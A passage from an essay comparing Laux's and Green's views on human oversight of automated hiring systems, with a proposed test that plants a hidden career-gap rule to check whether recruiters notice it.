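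Laux proposes six principles for institutions, including that overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively. How much collective decisions help depends on how independent the reviewers are. If two recruiters each notice 60% of wrongful rejections and their misses are unrelated, together they would notice 84%. If both trust the same score and overlook the same people, the second recruiter adds nothing. Laux derives his principles from democratic theory, not experiments on reviewers, so someone would still have to measure whether the principles help.

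Green and Laux both expect an untested overseer to fail, and both want the institution to be accountable for how the overseer's job is designed. They differ mainly on what should happen before there is good evidence that the oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use until its owner has provided that evidence, while Laux concentrates on safeguards for overseers who will sometimes make mistakes.

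The company could meet part of Green's demand in an afternoon. It could take last year's applications, secretly add a rule that rejects people with career gaps, and ask ten recruiters to approve the shortlist on the screen it plans to use. If none of them noticed the rule, the company would know before rejecting any real applicants that the recruiter's approval was not protecting them.
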